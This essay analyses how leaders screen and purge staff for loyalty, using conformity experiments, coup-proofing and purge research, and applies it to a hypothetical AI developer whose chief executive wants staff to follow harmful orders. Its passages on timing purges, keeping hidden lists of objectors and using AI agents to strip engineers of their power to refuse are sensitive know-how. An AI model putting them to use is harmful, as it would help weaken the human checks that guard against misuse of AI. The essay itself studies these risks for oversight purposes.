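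The conclusion about leaks depends on p, each person's chance of leaking. When p is 1%, the screen cuts the chance of a leak by more than half. A purge could lower p by frightening the resisters who remain. A purge that lowered it from 5% to 1% would reduce the chance of a leak from 99% to 26%. If the purge angered them instead and p rose to 10%, the chance would still be about 96%.

Limiting who knows about the order prevents leaks as effectively as that fear does. If resisters are as likely as other staff to be told, telling only a fifth of the staff leaves six resisters who know, and they probably won't leak. Leaders worried about leaks would therefore do better to combine a mediocre loyalty screen with limits on who knows than to keep looking for a more accurate screen.

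The formula also treats each resister's decision as independent, which is doubtful. They may all be waiting for the same thing, such as a journalist they trust or a law that protects them. In the extreme case, where either all of them leak or none does, the chance of a leak is 5% whether there are 100 resisters or 30. That is lower than the table suggests, but the screen would have done nothing to reduce it.

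Finally, the people who leave take their knowledge with them. If the 160 already know something damaging and each has a 1% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is about 80%. Most of them were not resisters, but losing their jobs for no good reason may have made them resentful. Screening people before giving the order therefore has another advantage, because those who are removed have less to disclose.

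As resisters become rarer, a larger share of the removals are mistakes. If only 20 of the 1,000 would resist, the same screen removes 14 of them along with 98 obedient people, so the company would lose seven useful employees for every resister it caught.

### What happens when a dissenter has an ally

The analysis so far assumes that resisters who survive a screen remain as determined as before. But psychologists have found that people are much less willing to stand out from a group when nobody supports them.

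*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on conformity. A group of seven to nine male students compared the lengths of lines and announced their answers aloud. All but one were working for the experimenter and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. People judging the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

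An ally who answered correctly reduced errors to about a fourth of that rate. FORRT's *Conformity*, a later overview of this research, gives a somewhat larger fall, from 32% to 5%. Errors also fell, to 9%, when the other dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's. Hearing somebody disagree seems to have made it easier for subjects to disagree, so an employee with eccentric objections might still make it easier for a colleague to raise a more serious one.

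Asch also tested what happens when a subject loses an ally partway through. The ally supported the subjects for the first six rounds, and during those rounds 18 of 27 were completely independent of the majority. When the ally then joined the majority, the subjects' errors rose to about the level seen in people who had never had an ally. In another version, the ally left the room for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less.

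If staff behaved the same way, leaders would gain more by persuading a dissenter to recant than by moving him to another office. They might gain as much by never hiring him, because his colleagues would then face a unanimous group from the start. But the students in Asch's experiment knew of an innocent reason for their ally's absence. Asch didn't test how they would have reacted if they believed the experimenter had thrown him out for disagreeing, which might have made them more frightened or more stubborn.

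Participants gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time when one person opposed them, 13.6% when two did and 31.8% when three did. Adding more opponents made little difference. An engineer whose four teammates all disagree with her could therefore feel about as much pressure as if she faced a much larger group, even if hundreds of people elsewhere in the company agree with her.

### Refusing an order

Judging lines is quite different from refusing to harm somebody. *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) describes an experiment that comes closer to such a refusal. An experimenter told each participant to give a man in another room increasingly severe electric shocks for each mistake he made in a learning task. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Of 40 participants who did this alone, 26 continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

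Another 40 participants worked alongside two more actors posing as volunteers. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210, and the experimenter told the participant to carry on without them. Only four participants went to the end. Many of the rest might have obeyed alone, but seeing two people refuse apparently allowed them to do what they already thought was right.

In a third version, the two companions obeyed every order without complaint, and 29 of 40 participants went to the end, only three more than when participants were alone. On this evidence, leaders would gain much more by removing people who openly refuse than by surrounding the others with enthusiastic loyalists.

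Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) gives a reason for caution about how much one dissenter influences others. Burger stopped the experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons, just after the man in the other room first demanded to be let out, and recorded whether participants were ready to go on. In the basic version, 28 of 40 (70%) were. In the other version, participants first watched someone posing as a volunteer give the shocks and then refuse to go beyond 90 volts. The experimenter then asked them to take over, and 19 of 30 (63%) were ready to continue past 150 volts.

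With groups this small, a true difference of twenty percentage points could easily go undetected, so Burger's result does not show that the refusal had no effect. The procedures also differed in several ways, and nobody can say which of them mattered. Milgram's participants saw two people refuse, both after the man had begun demanding to be released. Burger's participants saw one person refuse, before any such demand, when the refusal may have looked like squeamishness.

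It would be useful to know whether the second rebel was decisive. If one refusal rarely changes anything but two often do, leaders could tolerate one objector in each team and would only need to prevent a second. Asch found that a single ally was enough, but his ally usually stayed and kept disagreeing, while Burger's rebel stopped taking part. So an employee who resigns in protest may do less to help her colleagues resist than one who stays and refuses.

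### Leaders under threat, in a game

While these experiments test followers, *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies* (Bausch, 2018) tests whether people put in charge choose loyalty over ability. It starts with two formal models in which the possibility of a coup leads rulers to appoint loyal but less able commanders, or to rotate commanders so that none becomes too powerful.

In a laboratory experiment, groups of participants fought a war in every round, and each group's leader chose the general. Members of the leader's own subgroup made more loyal generals than outsiders did. Depending on the session, a general could attempt a coup, the group elected its leader, or the leader was secure. Leaders facing coups were more likely than the others to favour loyal generals or to rotate them, which reduced the group's chance of winning.

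The result is more convincing because losing a war also hurt the leader, which should have discouraged her from choosing a weak general. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler risks a coup only if the general knows more about the outside threat than he does. But the leaders in Bausch's game gave up ability for loyalty even though nobody had reason to disagree about that threat. The game offered them few ways to protect themselves other than choosing between two generals. A chief executive can also give an able deputy less access or pay her more, and so might choose differently.

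### What laboratory volunteers cannot show

Asch's subjects were college students who risked a little embarrassment among strangers. An AI researcher who refuses an order may risk her salary, her visa and long friendships. Those stakes could make her more obedient than Asch's students, but she also has more reason to care about being right, and she may have an offer from a rival company.

Milgram's and Burger's participants also had to decide within minutes, with the experimenter sitting nearby. Staff at a developer can usually go home, consult a lawyer and compare notes with colleagues in a private group chat, so obedience that depends on not having time to think should be weaker there. But managers of a large project can divide a harmful task so that nobody faces an order as plain as "give him the next shock".

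Obedience varied enormously across the 23 versions of Milgram's experiment, so it would be a mistake to take 65%, or any other figure, as the share of engineers who would obey. The experiments are better evidence of the direction of an ally's effect than of its size. An open ally generally makes dissent easier, so losing one should generally make it harder, though Burger's result suggests the effect can sometimes be small.

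### People who screen themselves

The experimenters assigned volunteers to conditions at random, but people choose which jobs to apply for. If those who would refuse certain work never apply, leaders can end up with a compliant staff without rejecting or dismissing anyone.

Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment*, tested whether mentioning prison in a newspaper advertisement changes who volunteers for a study. One advertisement invited students to take part in a psychological study, and the other was almost identical but called it a psychological study of prison life. Those who answered the second scored higher on measures including aggression, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy and altruism. The added words apparently attracted a different sort of person. The study did not include a simulated prison, so it is unclear how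 differently the two groups would have behaved as guards.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked university students in Bangalore to roll a die in private and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody could prove that an individual had lied, but students with improbably high totals had probably cheated, and they were more likely to want government jobs. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark, where more honest students tended to prefer the public sector.

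Reputation probably explains part of the difference, since Denmark's civil service is known for being clean and India's is often thought corrupt. If so, an AI company could change who applies by changing what it is known for. A developer that advertised military work would presumably lose some applicants who object to it and gain others who are drawn to it. One known for safety research might attract the people most likely to refuse a dangerous order, which would make screening harder for its leaders than for their competitors.

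Existing staff can also screen themselves out by resigning. The dozen or so Google employees who resigned over Project Maven put pressure on the company, but these determined objectors were also gone by the time of the Gemini deal, so Google had no need to screen them out.

Letting people opt out is an unreliable way to identify dissenters when their colleagues are watching. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland whose commander allowed his men to opt out before ordering a massacre of Jews. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 did so at once. Roughly a fifth of the others later avoided killing by deliberately missing or slipping away, while the rest murdered about 1,500 people. Only about one in nine of the men who refused or avoided killing had accepted the commander's initial offer.

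It is even harder to select staff who would follow a secret order. Applicants can respond only to what they know or suspect about a job, and leaders planning something unlawful would not advertise it. A developer known for military contracts might end up with engineers who are happy to build weapons for an elected government but would be appalled if the chief executive asked them to help him keep control of it.

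## What cross-country data show about purges and coup-proofing

Dictators have good reason to fear the people who work for them. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, cites a count of 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings 32. Political scientists have therefore collected a lot of data on what rulers do to their officers and ministers, and how long they last afterwards as rulers.

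### Coup-proofing in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Much of this work starts from James Quinlivan's 1999 article *Coup-Proofing*, which compares three Middle Eastern regimes that had survived for decades. Their rulers had settled on similar methods. They relied on relatives and a second armed force, gave the posts that mattered most in a coup to members of their own ethnic or religious group, and ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They also spent heavily on these measures and encouraged regular officers to become technically expert.

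The rulers applied the strictest loyalty tests to only a small number of posts and recruited more widely for the rest. An AI developer's leadership could likewise screen only the people who control the model weights and the largest training runs, which would be much cheaper and less conspicuous than screening everyone.

Researchers need data on many countries, including those where the leader lost power, because three long-lived regimes cannot show which of these measures kept the rulers in power or whether other rulers did the same things and fell anyway.

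### Leaders purge when their opponents are weak

Jun Sudduth (formerly Koga) collected news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2016), Sudduth counts a purge in any year when a leader dismissed, replaced or demoted military officers or security ministers for political reasons. The targets were popular with their colleagues, had criticised the leader's policies, or were people the leader suspected of plotting. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of the 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten.

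It would be natural to expect most purges when the danger of a coup is greatest. Sudduth argues the opposite, because officers can usually see a purge coming and may strike first. Suppose that a coup would succeed with probability p1 now, and with probability p2 later if the leader left the officers alone. A purge of strength c reduces the later probability to p2/(1 + c). The officers put up with the purge as long as

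p2 / (1 + c) ≥ p1

For example, if the officers have a 10% chance of a successful coup now but expect it to recover to 40%, the leader can purge them until their future chance is also 10% without giving them a reason to act immediately. If their chance now is 30%, he can only reduce their future chance to 30%. If they are stronger now than they ever expect to be again, they will attempt a coup whether or not he purges them.

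To test this, Sudduth looked at the period after a successful coup, when officers are briefly weak. Everyone has just seen how many armed men support the new ruler, so few will join a plot against him. Leaders who came to power this way were unusually safe from another coup for roughly their first three years, and they were more likely than other leaders to purge during roughly their first six years. Leaders who came to power by other means were most at risk of a coup just after taking office, when they purged least.

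Revenge by new rulers does not fully explain the result. Sudduth left out from her analysis officers who had fought against the leader during the coup, and the pattern remained when she also left out those connected with the previous government.

She then estimated each leader's risk of a coup year by year. Leaders purged more officers, and more senior ones, when the risk was lower than usual for their country. This second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because she calculated the risk partly from how the leader took power and how long he had ruled, which she had also used in the first test. She also had to drop ten countries, including North Korea and East Germany, for lack of information, so the data may be least reliable for the most secretive regimes.

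Company leaders who behaved similarly would remove likely resisters during a quiet period, perhaps just after a failed protest like the one at Google in 2026, or when rival companies had stopped hiring. A board or regulator that started looking for purges only after an open dispute began would probably be too late.

However, the reasoning changes if staff are losing power permanently. In Sudduth's account, officers tolerate a purge because they expect to regain power. Engineers who expect AI to replace them within two years have no such reason to wait, and would do better to resist while the company still needs them. Their chief executive might do best to avoid provoking them until the company can do without them.

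### When a dismissal provokes the revolt

Some leaders have misjudged when they could safely dismiss a commander. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Sudduth notes that Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours they had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals*, describe a similar case in Niger, where President Mohamed Bazoum decided in July 2023 to replace the head of his presidential guard, who overthrew him two days later.

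A slow dismissal can be dangerous too. Angola's president removed his interior minister, Nito Alves, in 1976 but left him in the ruling party's top ranks for months. Alves used the time to find others who expected to be removed, then launched a coup that failed only because Cuban troops intervened.

Stories like these cannot show how often purges backfire, because purges that nobody resists are much less memorable. Kristen Harkness's *The Ethnic Army and the State* (2016) looks for a more general pattern across African armies after independence. Some leaders tried to fill the officer corps with members of their own ethnic group, or to break up an army that a predecessor had built this way. Harkness found that these attempts made coups more likely, because officers from the wrong group saw they were about to lose their careers and acted first.

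An ethnic test is unusually provocative because every officer knows in advance whether he will fail it. A company could make the same mistake by using a public criterion. If an AI developer dismissed several employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the other named signatories would know they might be next and could use the list to find one another. If the leadership relied on managers' private judgements instead, employees would have less warning and less reason to act together.

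### Whom new dictators remove

Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, ask which colleagues a dictator removes after a coup that replaces the whole regime. They count 147 dictators who came to power this way between 1946 and 2020. Their data cover fewer cases, with 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000. To count as purged, a member had to be expelled from the ruling body and lose every other powerful post.

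| Member of the ruling body | Number | Purged |
|---|---|---|
| Military or security figure, leading coup plotter | 82 | 14 (17%) |
| Military or security figure, not a leading plotter | 114 | 4 (4%) |
| Civilian, leading coup plotter | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| Civilian, not a leading plotter | 84 | 12 (14%) |

Among military and security figures, those who had led the coup that brought the dictator to power were almost five times as likely to be purged as those who had not. They had helped the dictator, but they had also shown that they were willing and able to overthrow a ruler. Dictators tended to spare other military men, whom they needed against foreign enemies and popular uprisings.

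These figures are based on only 31 purges. Goldring and Matthews did not choose the 32 bodies at random, and a few lasted only days, which left the leader little time to purge anyone. However, the difference between the two military groups remained after they controlled for differences between leaders and between years.

A ruler can purge the wrong people. After the 1968 coup in Iraq, President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr removed the two generals who had led it with him. He kept Saddam Hussein, who had played only a small part in the coup, and Saddam forced him out in 1979.

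The employees who organised the campaign to bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 were in a position a little like the leading plotters'. They had done him a great service, but had also shown that staff could defeat the people formally in charge. A chief executive who thought like these dictators would worry about his most effective supporters as well as his critics.

### What changes after a failed coup

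A failed coup reveals a ruler's enemies and frightens others who might have joined them. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, which accompanies a study of how dictators concentrate power after failed coups, reports separate results for several of the steps they take. Military purges were between 8 and 16 percentage points more likely after a failed coup, depending on which list of coups the researchers used. Appointments based on loyalty also increased, and showed the largest effect of all the measures. But the researchers scored these appointments on a three-step scale and purges as yes or no, so the two effects are hard to compare directly.

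Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars had no similar effect, so dictators do not seem to tighten their grip after every kind of violent threat. Dictators had more personal power in the years after a failed coup but had not been gaining it significantly faster beforehand, which makes it less likely that a power grab caused the coup attempt.

*The Morning After* (Bokobza et al., 2022) finds that after a failed coup, dictators distrusted prominent ministers, especially those with access to weapons or diplomatic contacts. Ministers who were new to the post or outside the dictator's party were at particular risk of being replaced, while loyal veterans with minor portfolios were at no more risk than usual.

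A ruler can also respond by counterbalancing, which means building up presidential guards, militarised police or other armed forces outside the army's command. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* (2021), coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this. Escribà-Folch, Böhmelt and Pilster (2020) argue that counterbalancing particularly appeals to personalist dictators, who have weak institutions and few supporters.

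An army may retaliate when it sees the ruler building a rival force to counterbalance it. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, argues that a failed coup gives the ruler a safer opportunity to build one. He compared changes in counterbalancing in countries that had a failed coup with changes elsewhere, and found a statistically significant but moderate increase after failed coups.

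A chief executive might want a second group able to do the same essential work as his staff, much as a ruler might want a second army. If contractors or AI agents could run a training job, the engineers who normally run it would lose much of their power to refuse. The engineers would probably notice while he was setting this up, as soldiers would.

### Turkey after July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government. The attempt killed about 250 people, not counting plotters, and had largely collapsed by morning. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied ordering it.

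On 16 July 2016 the board that supervises Turkey's courts suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors. Two days later the interior ministry suspended nearly 8,000 police officers, and the day after that the education ministry suspended about 15,000 of its staff. By the end of the month the government had discharged 149 generals and admirals, about two-fifths of the total. During a state of emergency that lasted until July 2018, it dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree.

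Nobody could have investigated 2,745 judges and prosecutors overnight, so officials must have had most of the names already. Johannes Hahn, the European Union's commissioner for relations with candidate countries, said publicly within three days that the lists appeared to have existed beforehand. Turkish officials largely confirmed this, saying that the intelligence service had long been investigating Gülen's followers and had identified tens of thousands of them through a messaging app called ByLock.

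Government officials may have drawn up the lists for slower use, through trials and retirements, and then found after the coup attempt that they could use them all at once. The lists therefore don't show that the government wanted the coup, let alone staged it. Before July, suspending thousands of judges would have caused an outcry and perhaps a revolt. Afterwards, the people who might have resisted were in prison, in hiding or afraid of looking like plotters. This fits Sudduth's account of timing very well.

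The expectation of a purge may also have helped cause the coup. Turkey's senior military council was due to meet in August, and many observers think the plotters acted in July because they expected it to remove them. If so, they resembled the officers Sudduth describes, who are stronger now than they will be later.

Most of the people dismissed were teachers, police officers and other officials whom nobody accused of fighting on the night of the coup. The government later set up a review commission, which reinstated about one in seven applicants. That rate is a poor guide to how many dismissals were mistaken, because the government chose most of the commission's members and had an interest in defending its own decisions.

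At an AI developer, a serious leak or the theft of model weights could have the same effect as the failed coup. If executives had quietly kept a list of employees who objected to their plans, they could dismiss forty of them within a week of a theft and call it a security measure. Colleagues who objected would seem to be siding with the thief. Dismissals that came faster than any investigation could have identified suspects would be good evidence that the list already existed. They would be weaker evidence of a political purpose, since a company planning ordinary layoffs would also have names ready.

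### Do purges keep leaders in power?

The evidence on whether purges help dictators stay in office longer is mixed. Goldring and Matthews cite work by Easton and Siverson (2018) on the aftermath of failed coups as initial evidence that they do. Baturo and Olar reach nearly the opposite conclusion about leaders who regularly dismiss people.

The study's main data are yearly cabinet lists for 402 leaders in 109 countries from 1967 to 2020. It distinguishes dismissals, in which a minister leaves the cabinet for good, from reshuffles, in which the leader moves a minister to another post or brings one back. On average, dictators dismissed 22% of their ministers in a year and reshuffled 18%.

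A leader's estimated chance of losing office the next year rises from 6.5% to 23.5% as the share of ministers dismissed goes from its lowest to its highest value. It falls from 12% to 4% as the share reshuffled goes from its lowest to its highest value. Few leaders are near these extremes, so the usual differences are smaller. Leaders who lasted more than ten years dismissed 18% of ministers a year, while other leaders dismissed 32%. Based on Baturo and Olar's estimates, a difference of that size raises the odds of losing office by about a quarter.

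Frequent dismissals may lead the remaining ministers to expect the same treatment, which gives them a reason to act against the leader first. A minister who expects to be moved to another post can still look forward to a career, and never stays anywhere long enough to build a following. Sergey Naryshkin, for instance, has served Vladimir Putin in the presidential administration, the cabinet, parliament and the foreign intelligence service. Only about 5% of Russia's top officials left the ruling group each year in the period studied, mostly through retirement.

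Dismissals were also associated with more coup attempts and lower national income. When dismissals followed a failed coup, however, the harm to the leader disappeared. Perhaps colleagues who kept their jobs could see why the others had lost theirs and did not expect to be next.

Being in trouble may lead a leader to dismiss more people, so the dismissals could be a symptom of his weakness. The result held when Baturo and Olar controlled for protests, earlier coup attempts, economic growth and regime type. They also found that dismissals did not predict which leaders would die naturally in office, as they might if some hidden difference between countries explained the result. They still accept that such data cannot prove that dismissals cause leaders to fall.

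Baturo and Olar count a minister who leaves and later returns as reshuffled, not dismissed. Ministers have less chance to return if their leader soon falls, so this method could overstate dismissals by short-lived leaders. When Baturo and Olar instead counted every departure as a dismissal, their main findings did not change. They also found that dismissals endangered the leader in communist politburos, though only 34 leaders in that data lost office.

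Sudduth's findings make these results more striking, because if leaders purge mainly when they are safe, purges should look harmless in the data even if they do some damage. The two studies count different things, though, since many of the ministers in Baturo and Olar's data were never the leader's rivals and commanded no troops.

An AI company's leaders might decide to reassign troublesome staff instead of dismissing them, which works better for general managers than for specialists. A politician can run the transport ministry one year and the health ministry the next, but a researcher who has spent eight years studying how models represent information would use little of her expertise in a sales team. She would also probably understand why she had been moved, and other companies would be glad to hire her.

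### Why large elites may fail to resist

A leader may be safer when many of his subordinates are powerful enough to stop him than when only a few are, because each may leave the task to somebody else. Whoever tries to restrain the leader bears the risk alone, even though they all benefit if someone does it.

Suppose that a single objection from a senior manager would stop a dangerous order, that stopping it is worth 10 to each manager, and that whoever objects loses 2. If there are two managers and each is unsure what the other will do, each stays silent 20% of the time in equilibrium, so there is a 4% chance that nobody objects and the order goes ahead. With ten managers, each stays silent about 84% of the time, and the chance that the order goes ahead rises to about 17%.

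Recent research has looked for this pattern in dictatorships since 1946. It treated attempts by insiders to replace the leader but keep the regime as a sign of resistance. The army attempted fewer of these coups where the ruling party was stronger, and party officials attempted fewer where the army was stronger. Party officials also seemed to respond to how easily the army could stage a coup. Armies that depend on armoured vehicles find this harder, and a one-standard-deviation increase in mechanisation was associated with a 12% increase in the likelihood of a coup attempt by the party.

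The findings are preliminary. Another plausible explanation is that party officials hold back because they fear a powerful army would side with the leader against them. A group that is waiting for others to act is also hard to distinguish from one that is content with its ruler, though the statistical model was meant to allow for both.

Here people become less willing to act because others could act instead, whereas in the threshold models of the previous section they become more willing once others have acted. Both effects could occur at an AI developer. Before anyone has objected, a safety researcher may assume that the legal department will deal with an unlawful order, while the lawyers assume that the researchers will. Once several people have refused, joining them becomes safer. A leadership that relied on staff waiting for each other would not have to dismiss anyone, but it would run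 the risk that someone objected first.

### Officers with guns and engineers without them

These studies measure whether a leader fell, whether he faced a coup, or whom he removed. None measures whether subordinates carried out an order they thought wrong, which is what matters most to an executive who expects staff to refuse. An army that never attempts a coup might still refuse to fire on a crowd. The data are therefore better evidence of how leaders behave than of whether screening produces obedience.

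Officers can also retaliate in ways that engineers cannot. Sharif was arrested within a day of dismissing his army chief, whereas a chief executive who dismisses his head of research risks his company and his job. A chief executive may therefore purge staff at times when a dictator would consider it too dangerous.

Baturo and Olar point out that most dictatorships offer few other careers to officials who lose their posts, which helps explain why they rebel. Democratic leaders dismiss more of their ministers each year than dictators do (32% against 22%) without much fear of a coup. Their ministers can find other work, and voters usually decide when the leader goes. An AI company is probably more like a democratic cabinet than a dictator's, since its engineers can work elsewhere and its board can usually remove the chief executive. Dismissing a few engineers is more likely to make their colleagues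 look for other jobs than to start a revolt.

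## What loyalty-based selection costs an organisation

A purge that keeps a leader in power may still make the organisation's work worse. The damage is hard to measure by comparing organisations that purged their staff with others that did not, because a ruler may have purged an army that was already failing, or one so capable that he feared it. Economists and political scientists have therefore relied mostly on natural experiments, including some in which the leader changed while the staff stayed the same.

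### German science after 1933

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law that removed people of Jewish descent and the "politically unreliable" from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost about 15% of their researchers. This was mainly racial persecution and only partly a loyalty screen, since about four-fifths of the mathematicians who lost their posts were Jewish. But it is better evidence of the harm from losing staff than an ordinary purge would be, because the government ignored how good anyone was at mathematics, and a department's losses depended on whom it had happened to hire years earlier.

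Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, studied 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin five of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. He compared how students' results changed at departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere. Nazi policies that applied to every university, such as the quota on new students, cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Göttingen's long-standing excellence cannot explain it either, because he compared each department with its own past. He also checked in several ways whether the affected departments had already been declining before 1933, which would have made the comparison misleading, and found that they had not.

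Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other scientists cited its members' earlier papers. The table gives his estimates of what a student lost when that quality fell by one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between a department's quality and the average.

| Outcome for the student | Average | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
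| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had any citations at all | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 |

These effects are very large. *A lesson from history* (Times Higher Education, 2010) reported that students of highly cited professors suffered most. Many posts also stayed empty for years, partly because the state governments did not want to pay both the old professor's pension and the new one's salary.

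The professors who kept their jobs did much better than the students. In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger used the same dismissals to study physicists and chemists as well as mathematicians, and found no evidence that those who stayed became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very distinguished ones. His explanation, given in another version of the paper, is that young researchers depend on their own department because, unlike established professors, they do not yet belong to a professional network outside it.

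Close collaborators are an exception. In an early draft, Waldinger (2008) estimated that losing a co-author of average quality cut a physicist's output by about 12.5% and a chemist's by 16.5%. The effect appeared only for recent collaborations. Scientists who lost a very good co-author also published less work that hadn't involved him. The abstract of the published article omits these figures, so they deserve less weight than the main result.

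The finding about colleagues excludes the work that the dismissed scientists would have done themselves, so it does not capture the full loss from the purge. The 41 mathematicians who lost their posts in 1933 and 1934 were 18% of the professors but had produced 47% of the profession's output, weighted by citations. When the education minister asked in 1934 how mathematics at Göttingen was doing without its Jewish members, the mathematician David Hilbert is said to have replied that there was really none left.

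An AI developer's staff are probably more like the co-authors than the mathematicians who merely shared a building. Training a frontier model takes large teams working on the same code, whereas mathematicians in the 1930s wrote together so rarely that Waldinger could not study their co-authors. If a developer dismissed a few senior researchers, the people who worked with them would probably slow down within weeks. Its junior engineers would also learn less, but it might take years for anyone to notice.

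A third study, Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), follows whole departments until 1980 and compares the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings. A department that lost 10% of its scientists saw its output fall by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the fall from losing 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind decades later. Losing star scientists was especially harmful because they would have attracted other good ones.

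If AI research works the same way, a developer would recover sooner from losing a data centre than from losing researchers whom others want to work with. It could recruit replacements faster than a German university could in the 1930s, because it can pay very high salaries and hire from abroad. But candidates would know why the jobs were vacant, which might put some of them off.

### Whether staff who share the leader's aims work better

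Leaders often defend political appointments by saying that people who agree with them will work harder. Good evidence from the US government supports this. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, the civil servants who award contracts to private suppliers and monitor the work. The law protects their jobs, so most stay when a new president arrives, and a registered Democrat may serve under presidents of both parties.

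Spenkuch and colleagues compared each officer's contracts under a president of her own party with her contracts under other presidents. Because each officer is compared with herself, differences in ability between Democrats and Republicans cannot explain the result. A political mismatch raised the average cost overrun by about 1% of a contract's initial value, making the overrun about 6% larger. The effect was concentrated in large and unpredictable contracts, where an officer's effort matters most. It appeared around both the Bush-Obama and the Obama-Trump transitions, and the two groups of officers showed no sign of a difference in the years beforehand.

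Mismatched officers did not get harder contracts or heavier workloads, and good work counted no less toward promotion. Spenkuch and colleagues suspect that morale was the cause. In surveys of federal employees, people who were more likely to be Democrats reported putting in more effort under Democratic presidents. The surveys were anonymous and did not ask about party, so the researchers estimated it from each person's sex, minority status and department, which makes the morale explanation less certain than the effect on contracts.

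The leader's argument has some merit, but a saving of 1% is small, and it comes from comparing an officer with herself. Replacing her with an ally also changes the ability and experience of the person in the post. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) found that more competent procurement offices had considerably fewer delays and smaller overruns. The study used staff deaths to isolate the effect of competence, because a death changes an office's skills for reasons usually unrelated to its contracts. Much of the benefit seemed to come from cooperation within the office, which a purge would probably damage too. The leader gains from the replacement only if the ally is almost as good at the job as the officer she replaces.

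The officers were also responding to a government's aims. Hardly any of them would have known the president, so their behaviour is not evidence about personal loyalty. An AI company with a declared mission may likewise get more work out of employees who believe in that mission, so it might do well to select for that belief. But if the chief executive later abandoned the mission, the most committed employees would be mismatched, as some of the officers were, and they could start working less hard long before anyone refused an order.

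The size of this effect at a company is uncertain. Spenkuch and colleagues point out that unhappy staff in the private sector can leave or move to other tasks more easily than civil servants can, so fewer of them stay on and work half-heartedly. They leave open whether alignment matters more in companies or in government.

### Friends of the minister

Personal ties seem to have the opposite effect. Until 1930, the British minister in charge of the colonies could appoint whomever he liked as governors. Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, identified which governors were connected to the minister through ancestry, membership of the aristocracy, or the same elite schools and universities. Governors served fixed six-year terms, so they could gain or lose a connection partway through when the minister changed. This let Xu compare the same governor in the same colony with and without a connection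 to the minister.

*The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports that a colonial governor raised 4% less revenue a year when the minister in charge was a friend, mainly because he granted more tax exemptions to the settler elite. He also invested less in roads and other public goods. The revenue gap disappeared after a 1930 civil service reform limited the minister's power over appointments. If connected governors had simply been lazier, they would presumably have kept raising less revenue after the reform.

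The most likely reason is that a governor had less need to impress a minister who would look after him anyway. Connected governors' salaries were 10% higher because they got the better colonies. A chief executive who fills senior posts with old friends could have the same problem, even if they are all talented.

However, Xu did not measure loyalty itself. These governors may have been people a minister could rely on in a crisis, and he may have thought that worth losing 4% of the revenue. A chief executive who expects to give an unlawful order might make the same calculation.

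### The cost of replacing people at all

Replacing staff can do harm even if the newcomers are no less able. In Brazil, a new mayor can replace the staff of municipal schools. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost the next election with towns where it narrowly won. Because the elections were close, the two groups of towns should be alike in most other ways.

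Akhtari and colleagues showed in a 2018 draft that where an election changed the mayor's party, headmasters and teachers were much more likely to lose their posts, and pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. A drop of 0.08 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns were unaffected, so the cause was probably not a wider upheaval after the election. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), a replication that uses the same comparison of close elections, reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

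It is hard to tell how much of this damage came from the disruption and how much from the choice of replacements. The distinction matters a good deal to a leader because disruption can pass quickly, as new teachers learn their pupils' names within a month or two, while a bad headmaster may keep running the school badly for as long as the mayor protects him.

### Secret police and armies

A secret police force may lose less from choosing obedient people, because obedience is a large part of the job. *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (Adam Scharpf and Christian Glässel, 2020) examined the careers of all 4,287 officers who served in autocratic Argentina between 1975 and 1983. Officers who had performed poorly were more likely to join the secret police. They had little hope of promotion in the regular army, and some risked discharge, so they were willing to do work that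 more successful officers avoided.
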